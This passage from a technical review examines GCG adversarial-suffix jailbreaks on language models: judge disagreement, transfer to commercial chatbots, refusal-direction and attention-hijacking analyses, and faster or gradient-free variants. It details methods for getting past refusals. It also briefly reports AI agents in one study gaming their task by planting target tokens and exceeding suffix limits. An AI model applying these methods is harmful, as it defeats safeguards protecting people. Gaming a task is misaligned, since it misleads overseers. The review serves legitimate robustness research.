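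Oddly, a single universal suffix worked on 84% of new requests on Llama-2, while suffixes tailored to individual requests worked on only 56%. The HarmBench figures collected in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) show the reverse for the same model, with 34.5% for tailored suffixes and 20.0% for a universal one. The 84% comes from a single suffix, which may have worked unusually well by chance. When Meade and colleagues repeated the experiment with three suffixes per model, they closely matched the original results on Vicuna but found larger differences on Llama-2, where results varied a lot between the three suffixes.

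### How the judge changes the count

*Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B and AdvBench ranging from 23.7% to 88%. The 88% was measured on the requests used to train the suffix, and is the most favorable of the Llama-2 figures above. Some of the remaining variation comes from randomness between runs and from differences in requests, time limits and ways of judging an answer.

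The original check counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and Cakar and colleagues later used it for Soft-GCG. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, compared this check with GPT-4o's judgments of replies from two small models. With GPT-4o as the judge, the success rate on AdvBench fell from 93.3% to 62.6% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 68.7% to 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B.

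In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 GCG outputs to eight automatic judges, and one of the researchers labeled them all by hand. The table shows some of the resulting success rates.

| Judge | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
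| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o with stated criteria, yes or no | 4.4% | 4.6% |

The two models are about equally vulnerable according to the human labels, but Llama-3 looks safer under the HarmBench classifier and Llama-2 looks safer under the moderation tool. The moderation tool scores the reply without the request, and it flagged some refusals because they mentioned bombs. The HarmBench classifier missed many answers to requests for fake news and fake reviews.

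Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. Wan and colleagues counted it as a failed attack when a model agreed to give bomb-making instructions and then gave a recipe for a sauce. They required fake news to be plausibly damaging, which excluded obvious jokes, but they accepted weapons instructions that might not work. Large differences between attacks remain whichever judge is used, however. Under all eight judges, GCG was far less effective than an attack that edits the model's internal activations, which succeeded at least 65% of the time.

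The low rates in this table also reflect short searches. Wan and colleagues ran 100 steps with 64 trials each, or 6,400 evaluations per suffix, which is 2.5% of the number in the original attack. Tan and colleagues used 20,000, about 8%. They attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, only 4.0% of their attempts on AdvBench succeeded, compared with 12.3% on requests for harmful code.

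Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to attack, but their three models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. The HarmBench figures that Arditi and colleagues report show no such trend within the Llama-2 family. Tailored GCG suffixes succeeded 34.5% of the time on the model with 7 billion parameters, 28.0% on the one with 13 billion and 36.0% on the one with 70 billion. A low success rate from a weak search is also poor evidence that a model is robust, as the brute-force test showed for ARCA.

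### Transfer to commercial chatbots

The attack drew the most attention for its result on models whose weights Zou and colleagues did not have. They optimized two suffixes on the two Vicuna models, and a third on those plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
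| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes in a row | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of these four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's text gives different figures from the table. Its introduction reports success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a later summary reports 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The table is safer to use because it is the most detailed.

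In the last row, the attacker gets several attempts per request. For PaLM 2, the team also sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied, so the 66.0% allows up to 32 replies. This is a fair measure of what a persistent attacker can do, but a less informative one of how well any one suffix works. Joining the three suffixes helped greatly on GPT-3.5 but hurt on GPT-4, which often failed to understand the longer input and asked what the user meant.

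The suffixes also worked well when combined with manual rewording. One member of the team spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them to work.

Zou and colleagues suspect that the GPT models were so much more vulnerable than Claude 2 because of how Vicuna was trained. Its developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and research on images had shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its copies. Zou and colleagues propose testing this by making similar copies of other models and attacking those. They found that suffixes optimized on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the best average success over a group of commercial models, but an average over several targets doesn't show whether the gain was on Claude.

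Longer optimization eventually made transfer worse. In the run on four models, the loss dropped steeply during the first half of the 500 steps and then flattened. Success on the commercial models rose during the first half and fell during the second. Zou and colleagues see this as overfitting. The search accepts any swap that lowers the loss on the source models, whether the swap exploits a weakness that many models have or a quirk of those four. Plausibly, the common weaknesses bring the large early gains, and the search then adapts the suffix to the quirks in ways that make it exploit the common weaknesses less well.

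### Do the suffixes really transfer?

Meade and colleagues tested suffix transfer on 13 open models. They optimized three suffixes on each of three groups of Vicuna and Guanaco models from the original paper, then measured how much each suffix raised the rate of harmful answers compared with the request alone. They used Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content, to judge the answers. Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero.

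The developers of all three of those models used preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers, whereas models such as Vicuna and Guanaco learned only by imitating example answers. Optimizing suffixes directly on preference-trained models didn't help much either. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points on average, and they did not carry over to the 7-billion-parameter version.

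A suffix that fails on the model it was optimized against is weak evidence about transfer, and Meade and colleagues acknowledge that many of their runs had not converged after 24 hours. The Vicuna suffixes are better evidence, since the attack succeeded on Vicuna within a few steps. Meade's team reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They caution against reading much into either result, because companies can change their models and filters without notice. Zou's team had already warned OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

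A model can evidently learn when to refuse without becoming hard to attack. In one experiment, Meade and colleagues took the version of Llama-2 without refusal training and trained it to imitate the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The copy refused as reliably as the original, giving harmful answers to an average of 0.2% of the requests in five test sets. But GCG broke the copy within the first few steps, while the original took much longer to break.

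Transfer also depended heavily on the target in more recent tests. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) optimized suffixes for 100 AdvBench requests on each of five models with about 7 billion parameters and tried them on the other four, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Optimized on | DeepSeek | Qwen2.5 | Mistral | Llama-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
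| Qwen2.5 | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
| Mistral | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama-2 | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

No suffix from another model worked on Llama-2, though suffixes from Llama-2 did comparatively well on other models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Suffixes transferred better from a small Llama 3.2 model, which was hard to jailbreak, to a small Qwen2.5 model, which was easy to jailbreak, than in the other direction. An attacker may therefore do best to optimize on the most resistant model that GCG can still break.

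Eddoubi and colleagues also moved the finished tokens from the end of the request to the front. When they counted an attack as successful if it worked in either position, the success rate on Vicuna for suffixes from the other four models rose from 15–25% to 52–73%. Perhaps almost any strange text in front of a request weakens Vicuna's refusals, in which case part of the apparent transfer is due to Vicuna's fragility.

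A suffix that fails to transfer can still be a useful starting point for a search on the target model. On Llama-2, suffixes optimized on several models for direct transfer succeeded on 15.9% of HarmBench test requests. When Liu and colleagues ran the first stage of their search on another model and the second stage on Llama-2, the success rate was between 25.2% and 29.6%. The second stage requires the target's weights, so this method can't be used against a chatbot whose weights are private.

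### What a suffix does inside the model

Some suffixes are partly readable. One that Zou and colleagues found contained a recognizable instruction to repeat the first sentence with "Sure" in front, although the search had started from meaningless filler. Most are harder to interpret, so researchers have looked at the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer.

Arditi and colleagues ran 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. For each model, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a vector, the "refusal direction". When they removed the component along this direction from all activations, the models mostly stopped refusing. When they added the vector to the activations, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.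 In a preliminary analysis, they found that an adversarial suffix suppresses this direction.

Ball and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale, with 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models. If aᵢ is the activation for request i and aᵢⱼ the activation for the same request with suffix j, they define the suffix's push as

push = aᵢ · r − aᵢⱼ · r

A suffix's push is how far it moves the activation against the refusal direction. On all four models, suffixes with a larger push tended to succeed more often on requests they were not optimized for. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and by about 35 on Llama-2. The new request's similarity to the original had little effect on success, which fits the existence of universal suffixes.

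The correlation is less informative than it looks because Ball and colleagues measured the push on the same combination of request and suffix whose outcome they were predicting. It partly reflects the fact that a weaker refusal signal goes with fewer refusals. They avoided this problem in another experiment by adding a reward for pushing to GCG's loss. With the best of six reward strengths, successes on Llama 3.2 rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000. This supports a causal role for the push, but the success rate was still only 2.1%, and the two strongest settings did worse than ordinary GCG.

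Ben-Tov and colleagues traced how the suffix affects the model by blocking attention between chosen parts of the input. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks on Gemma 2 2B, they blocked attention from the suffix to the marker that opens the model's turn, and nearly all of the attacks failed. Blocking other connections from the suffix made only some of them fail. GCG suffixes evidently work by controlling what the model computes at that marker, which had been an obstacle for earlier attacks.

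This does more than produce the word "Sure". When the team wrote the agreeing sentence into the reply themselves and blocked the same connection, most of the attacks still failed. When they copied the attention output at the marker from a successful attack into a failed one, the failed attack usually succeeded.

To measure how strongly a suffix controls the marker, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the vector Y that attention adds at the marker's last token into contributions from different parts of the input. The suffix's share is

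D = (Y_suffix · Y) / ‖Y‖²

and the shares of all parts add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored about one and a half times as high as other added texts, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the share of the harmful request shrank almost to nothing in some layers. The team calls this "hijacking". Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have higher scores, with a moderate correlation of 0.55 in the layer used for the main comparison.

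They also used the finding to strengthen the attack and to defend against it. Rewarding attention from the suffix to the marker during optimization raised the average share of requests on which a suffix worked from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1. The defense reduced the strongest 1% of connections from the user's text to the marker to a tenth of their strength. This lowered the success rate of a collection of attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and lowered scores on two tests of general ability by at most 2.2 percentage points. These attacks used suffixes optimized on the unmodified models, so an attacker who knew of the defense might still find suffixes that work.

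Hijacking may be specific to tokens at the end of a prompt. Eddoubi and colleagues optimized tokens placed before the request and found that, in successful attacks on Llama-2, most layers still gave more attention to the request than to the attacker's tokens. This doesn't directly conflict with the hijacking result, because they measured attention from the opening of the answer rather than from the marker. But prefixes were nearly as effective as suffixes on Llama-2, at 35% against 40%, and hijacking may not explain why prefixes work.

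## What the gradient contributes: comparisons with faster, broader and gradient-free search

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps. It then chooses among 512 trial suffixes by measuring their exact losses, and a search could measure random swaps in the same way. How much the shortlists help depends on how rare useful swaps are. If 1% of all possible swaps lower the loss, 512 random trials include at least one of them 99% of the time, so the gradient adds little. If only 0.01% do, random trials find one 5% of the time. A shortlist in which useful swaps were ten times as common would raise that to 40%.

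### Random swaps in place of the shortlist

Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Functional Homotopy*. They compared GCG with a search that picks a suffix position, tries random tokens from the whole vocabulary there, measures the exact losses and keeps the best swap. They attacked four models with 200 requests, half from AdvBench and half from HarmBench, and judged the answers with HarmBench's classifier. They stopped at 500 steps on the two models where nearly all attacks had already succeeded.

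| Model | GCG, 500 steps | Random swaps, 500 steps | GCG, 1,000 steps | Random swaps, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.5% | 28.0% | 63.5% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.5% | 33.5% | 59.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.5% | 98.5% | – | – |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.5% | 99.5% | – | – |

Random swaps are enough to break Mistral and Vicuna. On the Llama models, GCG outperforms random swaps by 11 to 26 percentage points at the same number of steps.

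But a GCG step took 85% longer than a random step, so 500 GCG steps took about as long as 925 random ones. The closest equal-time comparison is therefore between GCG after 500 steps and random swaps after 1,000. GCG is still well ahead on Llama-2, at 53.5% to 37.5%, but slightly behind on Llama-3, at 44.5% to 47.0%, a difference of five requests. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient improves results only marginally, which fits their Llama-3 figures but not their Llama-2 figures.

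The 85% is also surprisingly high. *Claudini* sets its computing budgets using the usual estimate that a backward pass takes twice as many operations as a forward pass. The gradient needs one of each, so it takes as many operations as three trials, or 0.6% of a step with 512 trials. Much of the measured delay therefore probably comes from smaller batches or the implementation. If we count operations instead of minutes, the equal-step comparison is close to fair, and the gradient helps on both Llama models.

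Part of GCG's lead over random swaps may come from how the two searches choose positions rather than from the gradient. The random search tries one position per step, whereas GCG compares candidate swaps across all positions. AutoPrompt also tries one position per step, and it did much worse than GCG on hard targets.

### A poor ranking can still give a useful shortlist

Wang and colleagues also measured how well the gradient ranks tokens. At four suffix positions in each of 20 requests, they tried every token in the vocabulary and ranked the tokens by exact loss. They compared this ranking with the gradient's using rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1. The gradient's ranking scored between 0.503 and 0.517 on the four models, while a random ranking scored about 0.50. On image attacks, the gradient's score is typically above 0.90.

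This result reveals little about GCG's shortlists. The score is the share of entries that the top d of both rankings have in common, averaged over every depth d. In a vocabulary of N tokens, a random ranking shares d/N of its top d entries on average. Its overall score can reach 0.50 only if all depths count about equally, so the score describes the whole vocabulary. GCG's shortlist holds 256 tokens per position, less than 1% of Llama-2's vocabulary. The gradient could be useless for ranking the other 99% and still pick out a group with unusually many good swaps.

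Within the shortlist, the gradient's ordering of tokens seems to be mostly noise. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) optimized a one-token suffix for 100 steps. Every ten steps, they compared the gradient's ranking of the 64 shortlisted tokens with the ranking by actual loss. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The sample is only 640 comparisons, as many as a single run would yield, but the result agrees with Cardoso and colleagues' larger test on Gemma 2 2B.

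Li and colleagues blame the length of the jump, as Lei and colleagues did for HotFlip's estimate. Their remedy is to add a penalty for distance. To replace token a with token b, the score becomes

∂L/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ + λ‖e_b − e_a‖

where lower is better and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10, agreement with the true ranking rose from 0.044 to 0.285.

The penalty can correct the ranking in the toy model, where the estimate alone wrongly puts C ahead of B. The estimates from A are −0.6 for B and −2.4 for C, and the distances are 0.5 and 2. With λ = 1.5, the scores become 0.15 and 0.60, so B, with the lower score, ranks first. The correction requires λ above 1.2; below that, C still ranks first.

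Faster-GCG makes two more changes. GCG samples evenly from each shortlist, but Faster-GCG draws the token of rank r with probability proportional to (K + 1 − r)^(1/τ), where K is the length of the shortlist. With the paper's settings, K = 32 and τ = 0.1, the top token gets 29% of the draws instead of 3%. Faster-GCG also records every suffix it has tested to avoid repeats, which make up about 6% of GCG's trials.

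Li and colleagues tested combinations of the changes on Llama-2-7B with 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 trials per step. For their success rate, they averaged harmfulness scores from two automatic judges, using the best of ten suffixes for each request.

| Distance penalty | Sampling favors top ranks | No repeats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
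| No | No | No | 58.2% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 59.2% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 63.9% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 42.2% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 66.0% |

Favoring the tokens that the plain gradient ranks highest gained almost nothing, as expected if their order is mostly noise. The same sampling made the search much less effective when it was used with the penalty but without a memory of past trials, presumably because the search kept testing the same few suffixes.

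The 63.9% is puzzling because, in the published algorithm, the plain gradient fixes the shortlist and the penalty only reorders it, which should make no difference if candidates are sampled uniformly. Avoiding repeats may have produced the gain, or the code may differ from the published algorithm. A run with only the memory switched on would have helped settle this, but the table doesn't include one.

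Exact testing makes up for much of the poor ranking. With 512 trials per step instead of 64, ordinary GCG rose from 58.2% to 65.5%, but its running time grew from 7 minutes to 49. Faster-GCG matched GCG's 512-trial result with only 64 trials, reaching 66.0%. With 512 trials it reached 67.2%, less than two points ahead of GCG. A better ranking mostly reduces the number of trials needed, so it helps less when the attacker can run many.

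With 64 trials per step, Faster-GCG averaged 69.5% across five models and GCG averaged 65.8%. The 78.1% in the paper's abstract comes from a variant that uses 40 tokens instead of 20 and can also place them before the request, so it doesn't measure the effect of better sampling alone.

### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

If the shortlist only has to be roughly right, an approximate gradient should do. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested this by removing the backward pass from GCG. They take the vector h that the model computes at an intermediate layer during the forward pass and predict the gradient from it with a linear formula:

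ĝ = A·h + b

They fitted A and b to 16,640 examples. To collect these examples, they ran ordinary GCG on 80 HarmBench requests, recorded 26 suffixes from each run, and added seven copies of each suffix, each with one token changed at random. The attack then uses ĝ to shortlist 64 tokens per position and tests swaps exactly as GCG does.

After 25 steps, the success rates on 320 other HarmBench requests were as follows:

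| Model | Computed gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |

The differences are well within the margin of error, and the predicted gradient made the attack 1.5 to 3 times as fast. (Fitting the formula takes time too, and the attacker may have to repeat it for each model and objective.)

This result may mean that the predictions are accurate, or that the shortlist does not need an accurate gradient. Ciosek and colleagues' attacks on embeddings, which follow the gradient step by step without testing alternatives, make the second explanation more plausible. Predicted gradients cut the success of ten-step PGD from 72.1% to 18.7% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.3% to 15.4% on Llama-2-7B. The comparison is indirect because the embedding attacks used separately fitted predictors, but errors in the gradient evidently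 did much more damage when no exact tests followed.

The experiment doesn't show whether GCG needs a gradient at all. Testing that would require a third version that used random shortlists but kept the exact tests. Ciosek and colleagues' random baseline, a single random suffix with no search, succeeded on 5.9% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama-2-7B. Comparison with this baseline shows that searching helps, but doesn't isolate the gradient's contribution.

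### Gradient-free search with an equal computing budget

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion developed the best-known random search for jailbreaks. It changes the suffix at random and keeps changes that make the model more likely to begin its answer with a word such as "Sure", so it needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. According to *Claudini*, the original attack also includes an elaborate prompt with instructions against refusing, a starting suffix prepared for each model, and a GPT-4 judge that ends the search once an answer succeeds. The search could also run for up to 10,000 steps, ten times as many as Wang and colleagues allowed. The prompt may account for much of the attack's success, so a high success rate for the full attack can't show that random search is as good as gradient search.

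*Claudini* removes these extras. Its equal-budget test on random target tokens counts only forward passes toward the budget of gradient-free methods. The table shows average losses over the five models.

| Method | Uses the gradient | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 4.43 |
| AutoPrompt | Yes | 9.24 |
| LLS, the best gradient-free method | No | 10.51 |
| Andriushchenko's random search, without the extras | No | 12.33 |
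| RAILS | No | 13.01 |
| Best-of-N, adapted to accept only improvements | No | 15.73 |

All four gradient-free methods did far worse than GCG. This is the strongest evidence that the gradient helps at equal compute, although the methods also differ in other ways. The task was to make the model output random tokens, which is much harder than getting it to begin with "Sure" and favors methods that can find rare swaps. On Vicuna, where almost any reasonable search works, the same methods might perform similarly.

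AutoPrompt's result shows that the gradient is not enough by itself. AutoPrompt shortlists tokens with the same gradient-based estimate as GCG, but its result is closer to that of the best gradient-free method than to GCG's.

The gradient contributes to the search, since changing how it is computed affects the loss. A version of GCG that rescales the gradient at the model's normalization layers reached an average loss of 3.23, and one that averages gradients over successive steps reached 3.85. However, ordinary GCG reached 3.26 after an automatic tuning program, Optuna, adjusted its settings, so a new method that beats GCG at its default settings may be no better than a well-tuned GCG.

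Faster-GCG did badly in this test, with an average loss between 10.5 and 11.0. *Claudini* cites the 2024 version of the paper, which used greedy sampling, and Faster-GCG's penalty may need retuning for a different task. Better results on jailbreak requests don't necessarily make a method a better general optimizer.

### Many short runs or one long one

GCG tests many suffixes at each step but continues from only one. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) splits the usual 500 steps among several runs. The method starts with ten runs of 30 steps, then gives the four most promising suffixes 50 more steps each. It chooses the final suffix from all 14 results.

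Xiao and colleagues also changed the rule for choosing suffixes. GCG usually scores a suffix by its average loss over all training requests, so a few easy requests can make it look good. They instead first exclude suffixes that bring too few requests below a loss threshold, then rank the rest by a combination of the average loss and the loss on the hardest half of the requests.

Each run optimized one universal suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 20 HarmBench requests and 128 trials per step, then tested it on 200 requests. The table gives averages over three runs.

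| Search | Success on Llama-2 | Average on seven other models |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 500 steps | 43.7% | 52.5% |
| Short runs, new rule only for choosing which to continue | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Short runs, new rule only for the final choice | 65.2% | 66.6% |
| Short runs, new rule for both choices | 78.7% | 69.7% |

Much of the gain comes from using the new rule for the final choice, which raises success on Llama-2 from 55.0% to 78.7%. Changing from one long run to the first version with short runs adds only 11.3 percentage points. The table has no version with short runs and the old rule throughout, so it doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. In a separate test with 500 steps in total, several runs always beat one, and ten was often the best number.

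A hand-written prompt also contributes to the absolute rates. The input includes an instruction on how to begin the answer, and the optimized tokens come before the request. Both searches used the same prompt, so the comparison between them is fair, but without a test of the prompt alone, we don't know how much the tokens add.

The reported reduction in time is harder to accept. The new search took 195 minutes and ordinary GCG took 471, although both ran 500 steps with the same number of trials. Xiao and colleagues credit the staged search, but dividing the same steps among more runs shouldn't by itself make them faster. The new search also did better with Yi-1.5-9B-Chat as the source model, raising success on that model from 70.5% to 81.0%. However, according to a note under the table of these results, the standard deviations are placeholders.

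Still, the result is consistent with earlier experiments, in which GCG runs differed greatly. An attacker therefore has reason to make several attempts and choose well among them.

### Are some suffix positions wasted?

A search could also save trials by ignoring positions that have no effect. *Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) looks for such positions by multiplying each suffix token's embedding by a learned number between 0 and 1. A penalty pushes each number towards 0 unless its token helps the attack. The method then deletes tokens with low numbers and restores them if the loss rises.

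They ran 250 steps of 512 trials on 50 AdvBench requests for each of three models. On average, the method removed 4.1% of a 20-token suffix, less than one token, and 7.5% of a 30-token suffix, a little over two. The most extreme case shortened 30 tokens to 18. Success stayed at 77% for the shorter suffixes and fell from 81% to 78% for the longer ones, a change within the margin of error. (Mu and colleagues used the lenient refusal-phrase check.)

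Almost every position therefore seems to contribute in this test. The method may miss some redundancy because it removes tokens only when the loss doesn't rise, and two tokens could each be needed only because the other is present. The attack became 16.5% to 17.0% faster on average, more than expected from the number of tokens deleted. Most of the speedup came from Llama-2-7B, while the time for 30-token suffixes on Vicuna hardly changed.

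### Making the model easier to attack first

Functional homotopy, the method that gave Wang and colleagues' paper its title, avoids difficult searches by changing the model. A homotopy is a gradual transformation of one problem into another. The attacker's tokens are discrete, but the model's weights are continuous, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. The attack has three stages:

1. Train the model to comply with harmful requests, and save many intermediate versions.
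2. Find a suffix that works on a version with weakened refusals.
3. Use that suffix as the starting point for a version closer to the original, and continue until it works on the original.

A two-token example shows why this can help. The suffix starts as A A, and the search accepts only single swaps that lower the loss.

| Suffix | Loss on the original model | Loss on the weakened model |
|---|---|---|
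| A A | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A B | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| B A | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B B | 0 | 0.1 |

On the original model, both single swaps from A A raise the loss, so the search is stuck. On the weakened model, the search can go from A A to A B and then to B B, which is also the best suffix for the original model.

Wang and colleagues combined the method with random swaps and with GCG. These are the success rates after 1,000 steps, on the same 200 requests as before:

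| Model | Random swaps | Random swaps with homotopy | GCG | GCG with homotopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 37.5% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.0% | 76.5% | 59.0% | 77.5% |

The paper's main comparison gives 63.5% for GCG on Llama-2, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. With good starting points, the gradient makes almost no difference. Presumably, useful swaps are common near a suffix that already works on a slightly weaker model, so random trials can find them.

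The budgets are not quite equal, however. To avoid attacking hundreds of saved versions in turn, Wang and colleagues try one halfway along the sequence and move towards the original after a success or towards the weaker versions after a failure. They don't count the steps spent on most failed attempts, so the reported totals understate the number of steps taken. The extra training takes only about 20 minutes for all 200 requests, while 1,000 steps on one request take about an hour.

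The attack's success also depends on how far the model is weakened. The test used 25 difficult requests per model, on which GCG had failed and the full method had succeeded. When the attack started from a version with less training towards compliance, it succeeded on only 13 of the 25 for Llama-2 and 6 for Llama-3.

The method needs more access than GCG because the attacker must retrain the model, and someone who can do that already has a copy that complies without any suffix. The result is therefore most useful for understanding the search. It indicates that in many of GCG's failures on Llama-2, a working suffix existed but the search did not find it. The brute-force test had found the same for ARCA.

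### Optimizers designed by AI agents

*Claudini* gave AI agents the code and results of 33 existing attacks and asked them to write better ones. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, wrote a new optimizer and tested it with a fixed computing budget. The agents could build on gradient-free methods, but the best designs of Claude Opus 4.6, the agent in the main experiments, all used gradients.

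The agents built their optimizers mostly from existing parts. The best optimizer for random target tokens started from the relaxation ADC and added the gradient rescaling that had improved GCG. It also summed the loss over parallel runs instead of averaging it, so that adding runs no longer weakened the update to each one. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same idea. Most of the agents' versions only changed the settings of an earlier one.

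Most of the new ideas were for searches that get stuck. One optimizer replaced some tokens at random after a period without progress. Another changed a few tokens, briefly optimized the result, and kept it if it was better than the previous suffix. Like the short runs and the weakened models, both methods help a search leave a suffix that no single token swap improves.

Access to earlier work greatly lowered the training loss. On the random-token task, Claude reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only GCG, even though it could search the internet. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. GPT-5.5 also found that it could place the target tokens in the starting suffix, which lowered the loss without improving the optimizer, and the researchers excluded that version. In another run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit and to reuse the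 best suffix from earlier runs, which lowered the training loss but did not help on new requests.

The legitimate designs carried over to practical attacks. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the best existing method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 new harmful requests. Two independent series of agent designs reached 75% and 80%. One used averaged gradients and scored candidates as another method does, and the other combined a version of GCG with the change-and-improve procedure.

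Optimizers that the agents developed on random tokens also succeeded in all 50 tests against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes. The best tuned older method reached 82%.

However, the improvement was uneven across models. On Llama-2-7B, the two agent designs with the lowest average loss scored 4.17 and 4.49, while GCG scored 4.15 with its default settings and 3.05 after tuning. Both designs did worse than GCG even though Llama-2 was one of the three models on which the agents had developed their methods.

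## Projected gradient descent on mixtures of tokens

At each step, GCG runs the model on hundreds of trial suffixes to change one token. A relaxation can adjust every position after a single forward and backward pass. But GBDA, which uses a relaxation, succeeded on only 4% of individual requests to Vicuna in Zou and colleagues' tests. In 2024, Geisler and colleagues tried a different relaxation with PGD, the standard attack on images.

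In their attack, each suffix position holds one weight for every token in the vocabulary. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The set of all such weight vectors is called the simplex. With three tokens it is a triangle, whose corners are the one-hot vectors and whose other points are mixtures. GBDA also gives the model mixtures, but it changes scores and turns them into weights with a softmax. PGD changes the weights themselves, as follows:

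1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every weight at every position, and subtract a multiple of it.
2. Project each position back onto the simplex.
3. Apply an "entropy projection", which concentrates the weight on fewer tokens.
4. Round by taking the token with the largest weight at each position.
5. Run the model on the rounded suffix and keep that suffix if its loss is the lowest so far.

The next step starts from the mixture weights rather than the rounded suffix, so small changes can add up, as they do in PEZ. The attack returns the best rounded suffix, so a low loss that only a mixture can reach does not count as a success.

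### Projection onto the simplex

Suppose a position has weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the gradient is (−3, −2, 2) and the step size is 0.1. The gradient step gives s = (0.9, 0.5, −0.1), which has a negative entry and adds up to 1.3. To find the nearest point on the simplex, the projection subtracts the same number ψ from every entry and replaces negative results with zero:

pᵢ = max(sᵢ − ψ, 0)

If the ρ largest entries stay positive, the total is 1 when

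ψ = (sum of the ρ largest entries − 1) / ρ

Keeping all three entries would require ψ = 0.1, which would make the third entry −0.2, so that entry has to be zero. Keeping the other two gives ψ = (1.4 − 1)/2 = 0.2, and the result is (0.7, 0.3, 0).

The projection can remove tokens completely, whereas a softmax gives every token some weight. In one run on Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, Geisler and colleagues found that the projections reduced the number of possible tokens per position from about 65,000 to about 10.

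### The entropy projection

After the first projection, a position can still hold a mixture of two or more tokens. The entropy projection measures how spread out the weights are with the Gini index, S = 1 − Σpᵢ², which is 0 for a single token and grows as the weight spreads out. For the weights (0.7, 0.3, 0), S = 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42.

Let m be the number of non-zero weights and c the even mixture of the same m tokens, so each of c's non-zero entries is 1/m. The squared distance from p to c is

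‖p − c‖² = Σpᵢ² − 2Σpᵢcᵢ + Σcᵢ² = (1 − S) − 2/m + 1/m = 1 − S − 1/m

A lower Gini index therefore means a greater distance from the even mixture. To reach a target index, the projection moves p directly away from c until the distance is R = √(1 − S_target − 1/m).

In the example, c is (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the distance from c to p is √0.08 ≈ 0.28. A target of 0.20 requires a distance of √0.30 ≈ 0.55, almost twice as far, so the weights become about (0.89, 0.11, 0).

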